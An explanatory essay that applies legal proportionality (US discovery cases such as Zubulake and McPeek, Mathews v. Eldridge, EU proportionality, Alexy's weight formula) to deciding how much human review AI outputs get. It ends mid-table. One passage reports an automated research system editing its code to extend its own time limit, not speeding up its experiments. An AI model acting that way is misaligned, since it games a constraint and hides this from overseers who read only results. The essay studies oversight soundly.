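# Matching human oversight of AI to the stakes: what legal proportionality offers

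## What is proportionality, and why would AI oversight need it?

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system produces and stepping in when something goes wrong. AI systems now produce far more than people have time to read, so any organisation that relies on human checking has to decide which outputs to check. An output here is one answer, decision or action that a person could review, such as a paragraph of tax advice, a refused loan or a deleted file. Courts have long faced a similar choice. A lawsuit can take up almost any amount of fact-finding, and judges limit it through proportionality, the legal principle that whoever imposes a burden must justify it by what it achieves and by what is at stake.

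### More outputs than readers

The gap is easiest to see in software development, because programmers log every change they make. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, reported in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged around 2,500 changes a day into the shared code that everyone works from in May 2026, and over 30,000 a day in September. Suppose that reading a change carefully takes ten minutes, which is a guess. Around 52 people reading for eight hours a day could then have kept up in May, but September would have required over 625.

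*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes how one group at Anthropic responded. The team builds Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which has its own codebase, and it treats human attention as the scarce resource. Automated tests and AI reviewers check every change, and a classifier then decides, based on risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always go to a person. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40 percent. This is decent evidence that one team could hand most of the reading to machines without obvious damage, although the share of undone changes doesn't include faults that nobody noticed.

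Elsewhere the rationing of review looks less planned. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had submitted to projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It found no recorded review of any kind for 61 percent of them, and no recorded review by a human for 84 percent. People may have read some changes without leaving a record, and the data date from 2025. In projects where the data included pull requests from both agents and human programmers, people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' changes and 31 percent of the humans'. Most of the unreviewed changes came from the other projects, so the lack of review may depend more on how a project is run than on who wrote the code.

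People skip review more often for some kinds of AI-written changes than for others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge changes without review and found that 69 percent of AI agents' changes to software tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. The rate for human-written changes hardly varied by type. The paper interprets this as a sign that projects choose what to review by perceived risk. Perceived risk may be a poor guide here, because a faulty test can let later errors through, and a team depends more on its tests once people stop reading the code.

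Another response to a shortage of reviewers is to accept less material. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how arXiv, the online archive of research papers, did this. By 2025 its computer-science section was receiving so many papers, an increase it attributed largely to AI-assisted writing, that it began to reject review articles and position papers unless they had already been peer reviewed elsewhere. In 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month. A business that has bought an AI system for its volume can hardly do the same, and it can't read everything either. Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a user who has to review every action of an AI agent loses much of the reason for having one. The business therefore has to divide up a review budget, meaning the total human time available for checking outputs in a given period.

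### Ways to spend a review budget

A person can check an AI system's output before it takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. Review before release can stop a mistake from doing any harm, but it delays every output, including those without errors.

In review after release, people check an AI's output after it has gone out. For example, a shop manager might go through the refunds that an AI assistant granted last week and reverse the mistaken ones. This suits errors that people can undo better than errors like a payment to a fraudster, which is harder to recall. The Claude Code team relies heavily on review after release. Anthropic's employees use new features before everyone else, and engineers can quickly switch off a feature or restore an earlier version.

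Looking afterwards can also fail because a finished result may not reveal how the system reached it. Passi and Singh cite an automated research system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the final results could easily have missed that.

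Random sampling gives every output a known chance of review, whatever anyone believes about its risk, so reviewers can estimate how often the system errs in places where nobody expected trouble. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) studies how to direct scarce human effort to the parts of an AI assessment most likely to change a decision, but it still recommends full audits of a random fraction of cases because AI errors are correlated. The same flaw recurs across cases, and nobody sees it if the selection rule keeps skipping the part that contains it.

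Escalation means moving an output to a more thorough or more senior level of review. A cashier who calls the supervisor about an unusually large refund is escalating. Escalation saves the supervisor's time for the cases that need it, provided the cashier notices them.

### Stakes, base rate and catch rate

The value of any of these methods depends on some quantities that are easy to confuse. Stakes are the size of the loss if an output is wrong and nobody corrects it. A wrong drug dose has higher stakes than a bad restaurant recommendation, even if the system makes both mistakes equally often. The base rate is the share of all outputs that contain an error. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong, counting only the outputs they review.

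In an invented example, an assistant sends 10,000 replies a day with a base rate of 1 percent, so 100 are wrong. Staff read a random fifth of all replies, including about 20 of the wrong ones. With a catch rate of 70 percent, they find 14, and the other 86 get through. If they read all 10,000, which would take five times the labour, they would find 70 and miss 30. Whether the extra labour is worth it depends on the stakes, since the 56 additional catches might save a few customers a wasted trip or save a few patients' lives.

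The number of errors can rise even when the base rate falls. If the Claude Code team's merged changes had exactly doubled and the share undone had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the number of undone changes would have risen by a fifth. Both published figures are minimums, so the actual number may have risen or fallen. The catch rate can also change. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers sometimes introduce errors. A calculation that counts every reviewed output as safe will therefore overstate the benefit of human checking.

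### How courts came to ration fact-finding

In the discovery stage of a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant information that the other side asks for, such as emails, contracts and personnel files. Suppose a company dismisses an employee, who sues and says the real reason was age. The employee asks for the manager's emails from the month of the dismissal, and then for ten years of emails from every manager in the company. If the company refuses the larger request, the employee can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order the company to hand over the emails.

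The judge cannot use relevance alone to limit the search, because the larger request may well be relevant. The ten years of emails could include a message that shows a habit of pushing out older staff. If they don't, the company will have paid lawyers to read millions of emails in a dispute over one person's salary.

Digital storage made this much worse. In *The Nuts and Bolts of the 2015 Discovery Amendments* (2015), a panel discussion among judges and lawyers, the Utah judge Derek Pullan estimated that the average computer user held about 100 gigabytes of data in 2008 and nearly 1,000 by 2012. According to Pullan, some people with good claims did not sue because it would cost more than they could hope to win, and some people facing weak claims settled to avoid the cost of discovery. Most of the panellists had worked on the reforms they were discussing, so they were not neutral. They also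 acknowledged that many cases involve little discovery; the trouble lay in those where requests grew without limit.

The federal rules had contained a proportionality requirement since 1983. Judge David Campbell, who chaired the committee that wrote the 2015 amendments, told the panel that most litigants and many judges seemed to have overlooked it. So the committee moved it into the sentence that defines what a party may request. Since then, a request has had to be both relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, and judges assess proportionality using six factors.

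AI oversight resembles discovery in that almost any output might be wrong, just as almost any email might be relevant, and that possibility alone doesn't justify the cost of checking. But the analogy has weaknesses. In discovery, the party that hands over the information usually pays for the search, so the party requesting it has a reason to ask for too much. A company that deploys AI often has a reason to review too little, because it pays the reviewers while a customer or patient may bear the loss from an error. A lawsuit also has an opponent who will complain to a judge, whereas someone who receives a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong.

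### Two legal ideas under one name

In discovery rules, proportionality means matching procedural effort to the stakes of a case. A dispute over a used car should not get as much fact-finding as one over a billion-dollar merger. Lawyers outside the United States, and constitutional lawyers generally, more often use the word for a test of whether a law or official decision burdens people more than its aim justifies. If a city wanted quieter nights, a ban on all outdoor music at any hour would probably fail this test. European Union law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*).

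Suppose a doctor must read every letter an AI system writes to a hospital's patients. Procedural proportionality concerns whether a letter confirming an appointment should get the same five minutes of review as a letter changing a prescription. The test of public measures concerns whether a regulator may impose this duty on hospitals at all, given the burden on them and whether a lighter duty would protect patients equally well. The answers can differ, because a regulator might be entitled to require human review even though a hospital that spent equal time on every letter would be using its doctors badly.

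Procedural proportionality is the closer model for deciding how to allocate reviewers' time. The proportionality test for public measures matters where the state sets a minimum level of oversight that an organisation must meet, however few reviewers it has.

### How far the idea has reached AI

Proportionality has entered AI mainly through regulation, which applies it to whole systems. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk, and its Article 14 requires that people oversee the high-risk ones. For example, someone must oversee a system that screens job applicants, but if it rejects 4,000 applicants in a day, the article doesn't specify which of those rejections that person should read.

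Since August 2025 the Act has required the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and EU law requires the regulator to keep such demands proportionate. Mougán and colleagues ask how much evaluation effort a regulator can legally justify, and they report that regulators lack methods for working this out. Without such methods, they warn, regulators may protect the public too little or burden companies too much. Their work is about testing a model rather than overseeing the millions of outputs it may go on to produce.

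Experiments have compared ways to ration the review of individual AI outputs, but the rules they test come from statistics and decision theory, not from courts. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes setting priority by how likely an answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could do anything about it, how much it matters and what the review costs. Most of these factors resemble those a judge weighs when deciding a discovery request. When reviewers could check a fifth of the outputs in the paper's benchmark, ranking by these four factors performed almost the same as ranking by risk alone on one measure. It did better on another, given the benchmark's own assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

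*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) gave human readers between 5 and 50 percent of cases, ranked by how much a reader's opinion was likely to improve the final decision. In the setting where readers' opinions could most readily change the best action, this ranking beat one that ignored what the reader might add, at every share tested. It had no consistent advantage in a control setting where readers' opinions were unlikely to change the best action.

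## How do courts weigh the proportionality factors in discovery disputes?

*Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, part of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lists six factors for US judges to weigh when deciding how much discovery to allow. Judges weigh them afresh in each dispute, with no fixed limits and no formula for ranking requests. This case-by-case balancing lets a judge take almost anything relevant into account, but it also makes the result hard to predict.

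### The six factors in one ruling

Oxbow, a group of companies that mine and sell coal, sued two railroads, alleging that they had conspired to inflate shipping prices. The railroads asked for documents from the files of William Koch, Oxbow's founder and chief executive. Oxbow had already searched nineteen other people's files and objected that searching Koch's would cost $250,000. In *Oxbow Carbon & Minerals LLC et al v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, Judge Harvey (2017) considered the proportionality factors one at a time to settle the dispute.

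To assess the importance of the issues, a judge considers whether the case matters for reasons other than money, or to people outside it. Oxbow had stated that a victory could save American shippers and consumers billions of dollars a year. Harvey accepted this claim and counted the factor in favour of the railroads' request. The amount in controversy is what the parties could gain or lose financially. It is usually the sum that the plaintiff claims in good faith, according to the Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015), a guide drafted by judges and practising lawyers. Oxbow claimed more than $50 million, which it wanted the court to triple. By the time of the ruling, it had lowered its estimate of the Koch search's cost to about $142,000.

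Judges weigh relative access to information by asking whether one side holds material that the other can't get elsewhere. The railroads had no other way to see Koch's files. Judges also consider the parties' resources, which include staff and technology as well as money. Oxbow told Harvey that it could afford the search. The committee that drafts the rules has warned that a party's wealth doesn't justify sending it unlimited requests, and that a party can't refuse discovery just because it is poor.

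The importance of the discovery depends on whether the material concerns a central question or a side issue, and on how much it would help settle that question. Koch's files held a smaller share of relevant documents than other employees' files, but Harvey gave weight to the fact that Koch owned and ran the company and had spoken publicly about the lawsuit. For the last factor, the judge compares the burden or expense with the likely benefit. This overlaps with the other factors, because a judge can hardly estimate the benefit of a search without deciding how important the material is.

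Harvey ordered Oxbow to produce the remaining documents at its own expense. Oxbow had argued only that the cost outweighed the benefit and had not addressed the other five factors.

### Why a small claim can justify a large search

None of the factors has a preset weight. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies explains that the committee reordered the factors in 2015 to defeat any argument that money mattered most because it came first. The importance of the issues now comes first, but that gives it no extra weight either.

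The committee had made the same point in 1983, when it wrote that cases about matters such as employment practices or free speech may have "importance far beyond the monetary amount involved". Suppose the police stop someone from handing out leaflets, and that person sues for $500. Searching the department's emails about its leafleting policy would cost $10,000. A judge would almost certainly refuse a search at that price in a dispute over a $500 sofa, but could allow it here because the outcome may affect how the police treat everyone else in the city.

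A fixed ranking of the factors would make rulings easier to predict, but it would also commit courts to one view of which factors matter most. Utah's state courts have gone further towards predictability by setting fixed limits on discovery based on the amount at stake.

### From 1983 to 2015

The committee publishes a note explaining each amendment, and judges often cite these notes. In 1980 it thought that discovery abuse was very serious in some cases but not common enough to justify changing the rules for all of them. By 1983 it had changed its mind. It remarked that judges had on the whole been reluctant to limit discovery, and the 1983 amendment required them to limit discovery that was unduly burdensome or expensive, given the needs of the case, the amount in controversy, the limits on the parties' resources and the importance of the issues. Under a companion rule, lawyers had to certify,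 by signing each request, response or objection, that it was reasonable by similar measures.

In 1993 the committee added two more factors: the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues, and how its burden compares with its benefit. It also split a long paragraph in two to make it easier to cite, which moved the proportionality test into a separate list of limitations, away from the sentence that defines what a party may request. The committee later conceded that this may have unintentionally softened the test. By 2000 it had heard repeatedly that courts were not using the limits as intended, so it added a cross-reference it called "otherwise redundant".

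When the committee moved the factors back into the definition in 2015, it also added relative access to information. McGuireWoods' *Rule 26a Best Practices Employment Litigators* (2015) quotes the drafters' explanation that the move would make the factors "more prominent" and encourage parties and courts to remember them. It was the fourth time in 32 years that the committee had given judges much the same instruction. Researchers have since studied whether the 2015 change affected what judges do.

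### Who has to explain what

The law firm Finnegan reported that some lawyers expected the 2015 change to make the requesting party prove that its request was proportional. The committee tried to prevent this in its note, which is printed with the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the note, a party that complains of a burden should describe it, because that party usually has far better information about it. The party that wants the material should be able to explain how it bears on the case. The judge then considers both explanations together with the other factors.

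Courts generally handle discovery disputes in steps. In *FTC v. Deere Company* (2025), which the US Federal Trade Commission brought against the tractor maker, the court said that the requesting party first shows that the material is relevant, and the objecting party then has to explain why the request is improper anyway. In a ruling from the month the amendment took effect, described in K&L Gates' *Court Applies Amended Rule 26, Concludes Burdens on Parties Resisting Discovery* (2015), a court had already concluded that the party resisting discovery must still object specifically and show that the request falls outside the permitted scope.

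A boilerplate objection fails this test. "Overly broad, unduly burdensome and not proportional" could apply to any request, so it gives the judge nothing to weigh. If it were enough, a party could refuse every request with one sentence and leave its opponent to guess at the facts. The Duke guidelines recommend that an objecting party give an informed estimate of the expense, explain how it arrived at the figure, and identify which part of the search or review is time-consuming.

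The requesting party can still lose if it doesn't justify its request. Mondaq's *Court Denies Motion to Compel* reports a December 2025 ruling in a case between the drug companies Harmony Biosciences and Lupin. The defendants had a narrow reason for seeking communications connected with expert witnesses, but they made a broad request. The federal court in Delaware found that they had not shown a substantial need for the material or that producing it would be proportional. The court was probably stricter because of the subject matter, since the federal rules protect many communications between lawyers and experts. In another case, the same court followed the usual approach and required the resisting party to show that a request was irrelevant or disproportionate.

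### From request to narrowed order

Megen Duffy sued Lawrence Memorial Hospital in Kansas as a whistleblower on behalf of the US government. She requested emergency-department records for every adult who had arrived with chest pain or a heart attack since October 2010, including any note of when staff first saw the patient. The hospital objected that this was an undue burden but gave no facts to support this. In February 2017, the judge rejected the objection and gave the hospital 14 days to produce the records (James, 2017, *Duffy v. Lawrence Memorial Hospital*).

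The hospital did not estimate the work until then. It found 15,574 patient records, and its staff timed the work on ten. One record could take 30 minutes, because the computer system could not separate an emergency visit from the rest of a patient's stay. At that rate the search would take 7,787 hours. Removing patients' personal details would bring the total to 8,982 hours and more than $230,000. The hospital asked to produce 252 randomly chosen records instead, plus five spares.

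James agreed. Duffy had not disputed the hospital's figures, and James noted that the original objection might have succeeded if the hospital had included those figures. Duffy compared random sampling to a raffle ticket but did not explain what was wrong with it. The new order covered less than 2 percent of the records, and James calculated that complying would take a little over 128 hours, not counting redaction.

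Duffy later suspected that the hospital had drawn its sample from the wrong group of patients, and after an in-person conference with the judge in May she filed another motion. She also wanted a larger sample and a separate one for each year. In August James found that the hospital had complied with the order and that Duffy had missed the deadline for challenging the sampling method. The hospital still had to hand over 41 extra records that it had offered. James complained that the sides were "talking past each other". The two sides could have avoided much of this dispute by agreeing on the population and the sample size before anyone drew the sample.

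### McPeek and the test run

Judges had developed this use of samples about 15 years earlier, in disputes over backup tapes. Organisations used to copy everything on a server to tape in case the system crashed. The tapes could preserve emails that people had since deleted, but nobody had sorted the contents by subject. A technician also had to restore each tape to a readable form before anyone could search it.

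Steven McPeek, an employee of the US Department of Justice, said officials had retaliated against him for accusing a former director of the Bureau of Prisons of sexual harassment. The department searched its ordinary electronic records, and McPeek asked it to search its backup tapes as well. The department estimated that restoring the email on one tape would take eight hours at no less than $93 an hour, or at least $744 a tape, not including the cost of reviewing the email.

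In *McPeek v. Ashcroft*, Facciola (2001) saw problems with making either party always pay for the search. If the department always paid, McPeek would have no reason to ask for anything less than every tape. The threat of a $300,000 search could also force a defendant to settle a $100,000 claim, whatever its merits. But if McPeek always paid, he would be paying for a search that the department would have had to fund itself had the records been on paper. Facciola borrowed the economic idea of marginal utility, the value of one more unit of something. The more likely a tape was to hold relevant information, the fairer it was to make the department search it at its own expense.

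Nobody knew how likely that was, so Facciola ordered a "test run". The department had to restore the emails of one supervisor, Robert Diegelman, for the year that began on July 1, 1998. On July 2, McPeek's lawyer had sent a letter complaining of retaliation. Facciola did not specify a number of tapes. The department had to record the time and money it spent and the results. Both sides could then argue about whether to continue.

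McPeek said that the test had produced useful evidence, while the department said that it had only produced more of what he already had. In a second opinion in 2003, Facciola compared the dates of the surviving tapes, seven for Diegelman and eight for another official, Janis Sposato, with the events in the lawsuit. Facciola reasoned that people mostly write about events around the time they happen, so a tape from before an event was very unlikely to help. Diegelman's last tape dated from May 6, 1998, 13 days before the request that he allegedly rejected out of spite.

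Facciola ordered a search of one more tape, from Sposato's computer at the end of January 2000, just after the department had broken up McPeek's unit. He put off deciding on one other official's tapes until the department clarified their dates. Neither opinion gives the total cost of the test run or divides it between the parties. Restoring fifteen tapes at $744 each would have cost about $11,000, so Facciola seems to have refused the wider search mainly because it was unlikely to find anything.

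### Zubulake and the divided bill

Laura Zubulake, an equities trader who earned about $650,000 a year at the bank UBS, sued it for sex discrimination and retaliation. UBS gave her about 100 pages of emails and insisted there were no more. It had never searched its backup tapes, according to an opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*. K&L Gates' *Zubulake I* reports that the judge thought it sensible in most such cases to restore a small sample first. The judge told UBS to restore five tapes of Zubulake's choice at its own expense.

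Zubulake chose her supervisor's email from May to September 2001, a period that included her formal discrimination complaint and ended just before her dismissal. Scheindlin (2003) reported the results in the July ruling in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*. The five tapes held 8,344 emails, including duplicates. A search for Zubulake's name and initials reduced these to 1,541, and UBS handed over the roughly 600 it considered relevant. The exercise cost $19,003, or about $32 for each email Zubulake received. UBS estimated that the other 72 tapes would cost $273,649, and it wanted her to pay.

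Zubulake presented 68 of the 600 emails as highly relevant. The supervisor had testified that he did not solicit a colleague's complaint about her, but in one email he suggested to the colleague how to word it. That email survived only on tape. But none of the 68 showed that he disliked her because she was a woman. Scheindlin concluded that the remaining tapes might be very valuable but that this was still speculative. She then applied seven factors for deciding who should pay when data is hard to reach.

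| Factor | Scheindlin's finding on making Zubulake pay |
|---|---|
| How closely the request targets relevant information | Against |
| Whether the information is available elsewhere | Slightly against |
| Cost compared with the amount in controversy | Against |
| Cost compared with each side's resources | Against, though she could perhaps afford some of it |
| Each side's ability and incentive to control costs | Neutral |
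| Importance of the issues | Neutral |
| Who benefits from the information | In favour |

The cost-shifting factors have a rough order of importance, unlike the six factors for the scope of discovery, and the first two count most. Scheindlin still didn't decide the matter by counting how many factors favored each side. She ordered Zubulake to pay 25 percent of the cost of restoring and searching the remaining tapes, and UBS to pay 75 percent. She wrote that a larger share for Zubulake might deter people from bringing good claims, but that some contribution was fair because the search might find nothing decisive.

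UBS had to pay for all of the lawyers' review. It had chosen a lawyer who charged $410 an hour, and Scheindlin thought the party who controls a cost should bear it. By UBS's estimates, Zubulake's share came to about $41,500, or 15 percent of the total.

The neutral finding on importance is a little surprising in a discrimination case. Scheindlin argued that such claims are common, and that the factor would become meaningless if every one of them counted as important enough to affect who pays. The committee's remarks about employment cases therefore allow a judge to give weight to a right, but don't guarantee that the judge will.

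Sampling the tapes also depended on UBS having kept them. Some were missing, and Zubulake asked for sanctions. In October 2003 Scheindlin ruled that UBS had had a duty to preserve them. Three years later another court used the same seven factors in a sex discrimination case and shifted 30 percent of the cost of restoring one former employee's email. According to K&L Gates' summary, *Quinby v. WestLB AG*, the court added that a party can't shift a cost it created by moving data to an inaccessible format when it should have expected a lawsuit.

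### The working method

The judges in these cases demanded evidence of the burden, started with the cheapest source likely to be informative, and looked at a sample before deciding again. Judges have recently also ordered samples of chatbot records.

Evidence of burden matters partly because even a careful estimate can be very wrong. Oxbow had expected to review about 214,000 of Koch's documents. When it ran the agreed search terms, only 82,600 came up, and the projected cost fell from $250,000 to $142,000. Two principles of the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, are that proportionality should depend on "information rather than speculation" and that discovery should begin with the most convenient and least expensive sources. The Justice Department had started that way, searching its ordinary files before anyone turned to the tapes.

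Sampling is most useful when no one knows whether the remaining material is worth obtaining. *EEOC v. FedEx Ground Package Systems Inc* (2021) cites a 2016 dispute in which the satellite-television company DIRECTV wanted material from the Federal Trade Commission. The court called the material's relevance "largely speculative" and ordered a random sample. K&L Gates' *Hagemeyer N. Am., Inc. v. Gateway Data Sci. Corp* (2004) describes a court that adopted the approach of *McPeek* and *Zubulake*. The court had the defendant restore five tapes the plaintiff chose, then required both sides to make new arguments about whether the full request was worth the expense.

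The second decision still takes judgement. Both sides in the Oxbow case accepted that about one in nine documents in a 10 percent random sample was relevant. Oxbow thought this proved that the search was wasteful. The railroads used the same rate to estimate that the full set held around 10,000 relevant documents, about as many as had come from each of the other employees.

How the parties choose the sample also matters. Scheindlin presumed that Zubulake's 68 best emails were reasonably representative of all 77 tapes. That is doubtful, because Zubulake had picked her supervisor's mailbox in the months when trouble was most likely. A targeted sample like hers is a good way to find out whether relevant evidence exists, but the parties need a random sample, like those in Oxbow and Duffy, to estimate how much there is.

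These rulings concern documents, so applying them to AI oversight is an inference. Suppose a bank's compliance team wants people to read more of an AI assistant's replies to customers, and the product team says it would cost too much. The product team could time reviewers on a few dozen replies, as the Kansas hospital did with ten patient records, and estimate the total cost. The compliance team could start with customer complaints, which the bank already has, and then read a random sample of ordinary replies. Both teams would then have evidence to discuss. A bank has no judge to reject vague objections, so it would need to give someone that authority.

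### Do judges undercount the benefits?

UBS could calculate the cost of its search to the cent, but the value of an email is unknown until someone reads it. Comparing cost with benefit may therefore favour the party that can document its costs. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a party with little access to the information in a case may also lack what it needs to estimate the value of more discovery.

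In a dispute decided in 2002, Murphy Oil wanted email from 93 backup tapes belonging to Fluor Daniel. Fluor Daniel's expert testified that retrieving it would cost over $6.2 million and take more than six months, not counting review time. K&L Gates' *Court Orders Plaintiff to Pay $6.2 Million for Production* (2004) reports that Murphy Oil offered no expert of its own. The court therefore felt bound to accept the figure and ordered Murphy Oil to pay.

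Defenders of balancing can reply that the rules don't require anyone to put a dollar value on a benefit. The requesting party has to explain why the material matters, and the judge can give weight to rights that have no price. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, says that some courts have become more willing to rebalance costs, but that making the requesting party pay remains the exception.

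A judge who doesn't know what a search would find can also compare its cost with the stakes of the case. K&L Gates describes a November 2015 ruling in Indiana, where the defendants had identified 38 people whose emails might be relevant but proposed to search only ten people's mailboxes. The court had no evidence of what the other 28 mailboxes contained, but it refused the proposal because a saving of $18,000 was too small in a high-value case to justify leaving them unsearched.

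Sampling is probably the best part of this reply, because it gives some evidence of the benefit before anyone pays for the full search. But it works much better for common material than for rare material. If one decisive email had been on only one of UBS's 77 tapes, and the parties had picked five tapes at random, they would have had about a 94 percent chance of missing it. A judge who stopped there would have badly underestimated the benefit of the full search. Scheindlin avoided that mistake by letting the search continue even though the sample contained no direct proof of discrimination.

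Other judges may not be as careful. Pardieck, in *The Shifting Sands of Cost Shifting*, finds "tremendous variability" in how federal courts interpret the cost-shifting factors and in what information they rely on. Pardieck would require the parties to cooperate before a judge considers shifting costs. That could help a party like Murphy Oil, which might otherwise reach the hearing with no figures of its own.

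## How do due process and European law decide how much safeguard is enough?

The US Constitution's due process guarantee requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property, and courts must decide how much procedure that means. European courts answer a similar question with the proportionality test for public measures. Both approaches compare a safeguard's benefits with its burdens. American courts weigh everything together, while European courts first reject measures that don't work or that a lighter measure could replace.

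### George Eldridge's benefits

George Eldridge began receiving US disability benefits in 1968 because of chronic anxiety and a strained back. In March 1972 the state agency monitoring his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. After obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended, and explained why. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency kept to its finding, and in July the federal government told him that his payments would stop after that month.

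Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider and, if that failed, gone to a hearing before an administrative judge. Instead he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his payments stopped. The Supreme Court had given welfare recipients that right in 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Two lower courts agreed with Eldridge, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two.

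In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) wrote for the majority that a court should consider three factors. The first is the private interest that the government's decision affects. The second is the risk that the existing procedures will lead to a mistake, together with the probable value of extra safeguards. The third is the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, this test remains an important standard for government benefit programmes.

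Eldridge's private interest was in uninterrupted payments, since anyone who eventually won would receive all the missed ones. People waited more than a year between losing their benefits and getting a decision after a hearing, and in 1965 the median savings of a disabled worker's family were $940. Powell accepted that the hardship could be significant but thought it was usually less than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits did not depend on being poor. About 480,000 of the 2 million disabled workers on these benefits also received a payment for people in financial need, and that programme already offered a hearing before cutting anyone off.

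On the risk of error, Powell reasoned that disability decisions depend mostly on medical reports, which an official can assess on paper, while welfare decisions more often depend on whether someone is telling the truth. A disability recipient's representative could also see the whole file, and the recipient could answer the agency's tentative finding in writing. An earlier hearing would therefore add little in most cases, and Powell thought procedure should fit the typical case rather than the exception.

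The government would have had to pay for more hearings and for benefits to ineligible people while they waited. Almost everyone would have asked for a hearing, since payments would have continued until it was over. The two sides' estimates of the cost differed widely, and Powell did not choose between them, concluding only that the cost "would not be insubstantial". He added that it might come "out of the pockets of the deserving", because money for any welfare programme is limited.

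### What one more safeguard adds

The factor about error concerns how many mistakes the extra safeguard would prevent, not how often officials get things wrong. Suppose one agency wrongly ends benefits for 10 of every 100 people because of a faulty laboratory test, and hearings would correct only one of those mistakes. Another agency wrongly ends benefits for 5 of every 100 because its staff misjudge who is honest, and hearings would correct four. The second agency has a much better reason to hold hearings, even though it makes half as many mistakes.

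Eldridge would have got a hearing if he had kept appealing, but he wanted one earlier. An earlier hearing would have helped only people who would win, by sparing them months without the money. Groups supporting Eldridge stressed that 58.6 percent of appeals against reconsidered decisions succeeded, but people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Measured against all denials of benefits, the reversal rate was 12.2 percent. About three-quarters of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, typically within two months. Without them, the rate was 3.3 percent, the closest of these figures to the share of people whom an earlier hearing could have spared a long wait.

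Powell did not rely on any of these figures. Recipients could submit new evidence at every stage, and 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination, so a reversal did not prove the original decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. The rates also leave out people who were wrongly cut off and never appealed. A company that overturns half of the AI decisions its customers challenge would face both problems if it used that figure as its error rate.

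Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, argued that the test dwells on questions of technique and neglects questions of value. For instance, a person may want to face the official deciding their case even if the meeting won't make the decision more accurate, and Powell's factors give little weight to that wish.

How much safeguard is enough can also change over time. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that changes in welfare programmes may require courts to weigh the factors again. Agencies now cut off benefits using automated decisions that recipients find difficult to challenge, and recipients are less likely to get a lawyer. A safeguard that added little when a doctor's report explained the decision could add much more when nobody can explain it.

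### The European test in order

In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, explained when a public authority may prohibit an economic activity. The prohibition must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several appropriate measures are available, the authority must use the least onerous. The disadvantages must also not be disproportionate to the aim. Lawyers usually call these steps suitability, necessity and balancing.

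Suppose a city wants fewer injuries from electric scooters. A rule that all scooters must be green would fail the suitability test because it would prevent hardly any injuries. A complete ban would fail the necessity test if a speed limit prevented just as many. If the ban prevented even slightly more, it would pass that test because the speed limit would be less effective. A court would then have to balance the two sides and decide whether preventing those few extra injuries justified taking away everybody's scooter.

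Courts give public authorities wide discretion at this last step. Wolters Kluwer's *Proportionality stricto sensu and the need for an autonomous EU rule-of-law review* quotes the EU court as asking whether the disadvantages for some businesses were "wholly disproportionate" to the advantages. According to the law firm Immigration Barrister, the court usually leaves out balancing when it states the test, though it has often included it when a party argued the point. Powell also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the officials who ran the disability programme.

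A judge who defers in this way only has to reject clearly excessive or inadequate safeguards. An organisation dividing up its reviewers' time has a harder task, because it must choose one of the many arrangements that a court would accept.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal theorist Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, tried to show that balancing follows a rational structure. He starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He then expresses the comparison as a formula:

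Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The letter i is the principle that the measure restricts, and j is the principle it serves. I is the intensity of the harm to i if the measure goes ahead, or to j if it doesn't. A light harm counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. W with a single letter is the principle's abstract weight, its importance apart from the case. The right to life, for example, weighs more than a general freedom to do as one likes. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions, which is 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. If the result is above 1, the restricted principle outweighs the other and the measure is unconstitutional. If it is below 1, the measure stands. If it is exactly 1, the principles are tied and the choice is left to the legislature.

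Alexy applies the formula to a ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The judges acknowledged that the factual case for the ban was uncertain but thought it plausible enough.

| Term | Meaning in the cannabis case | Value |
|---|---|---|
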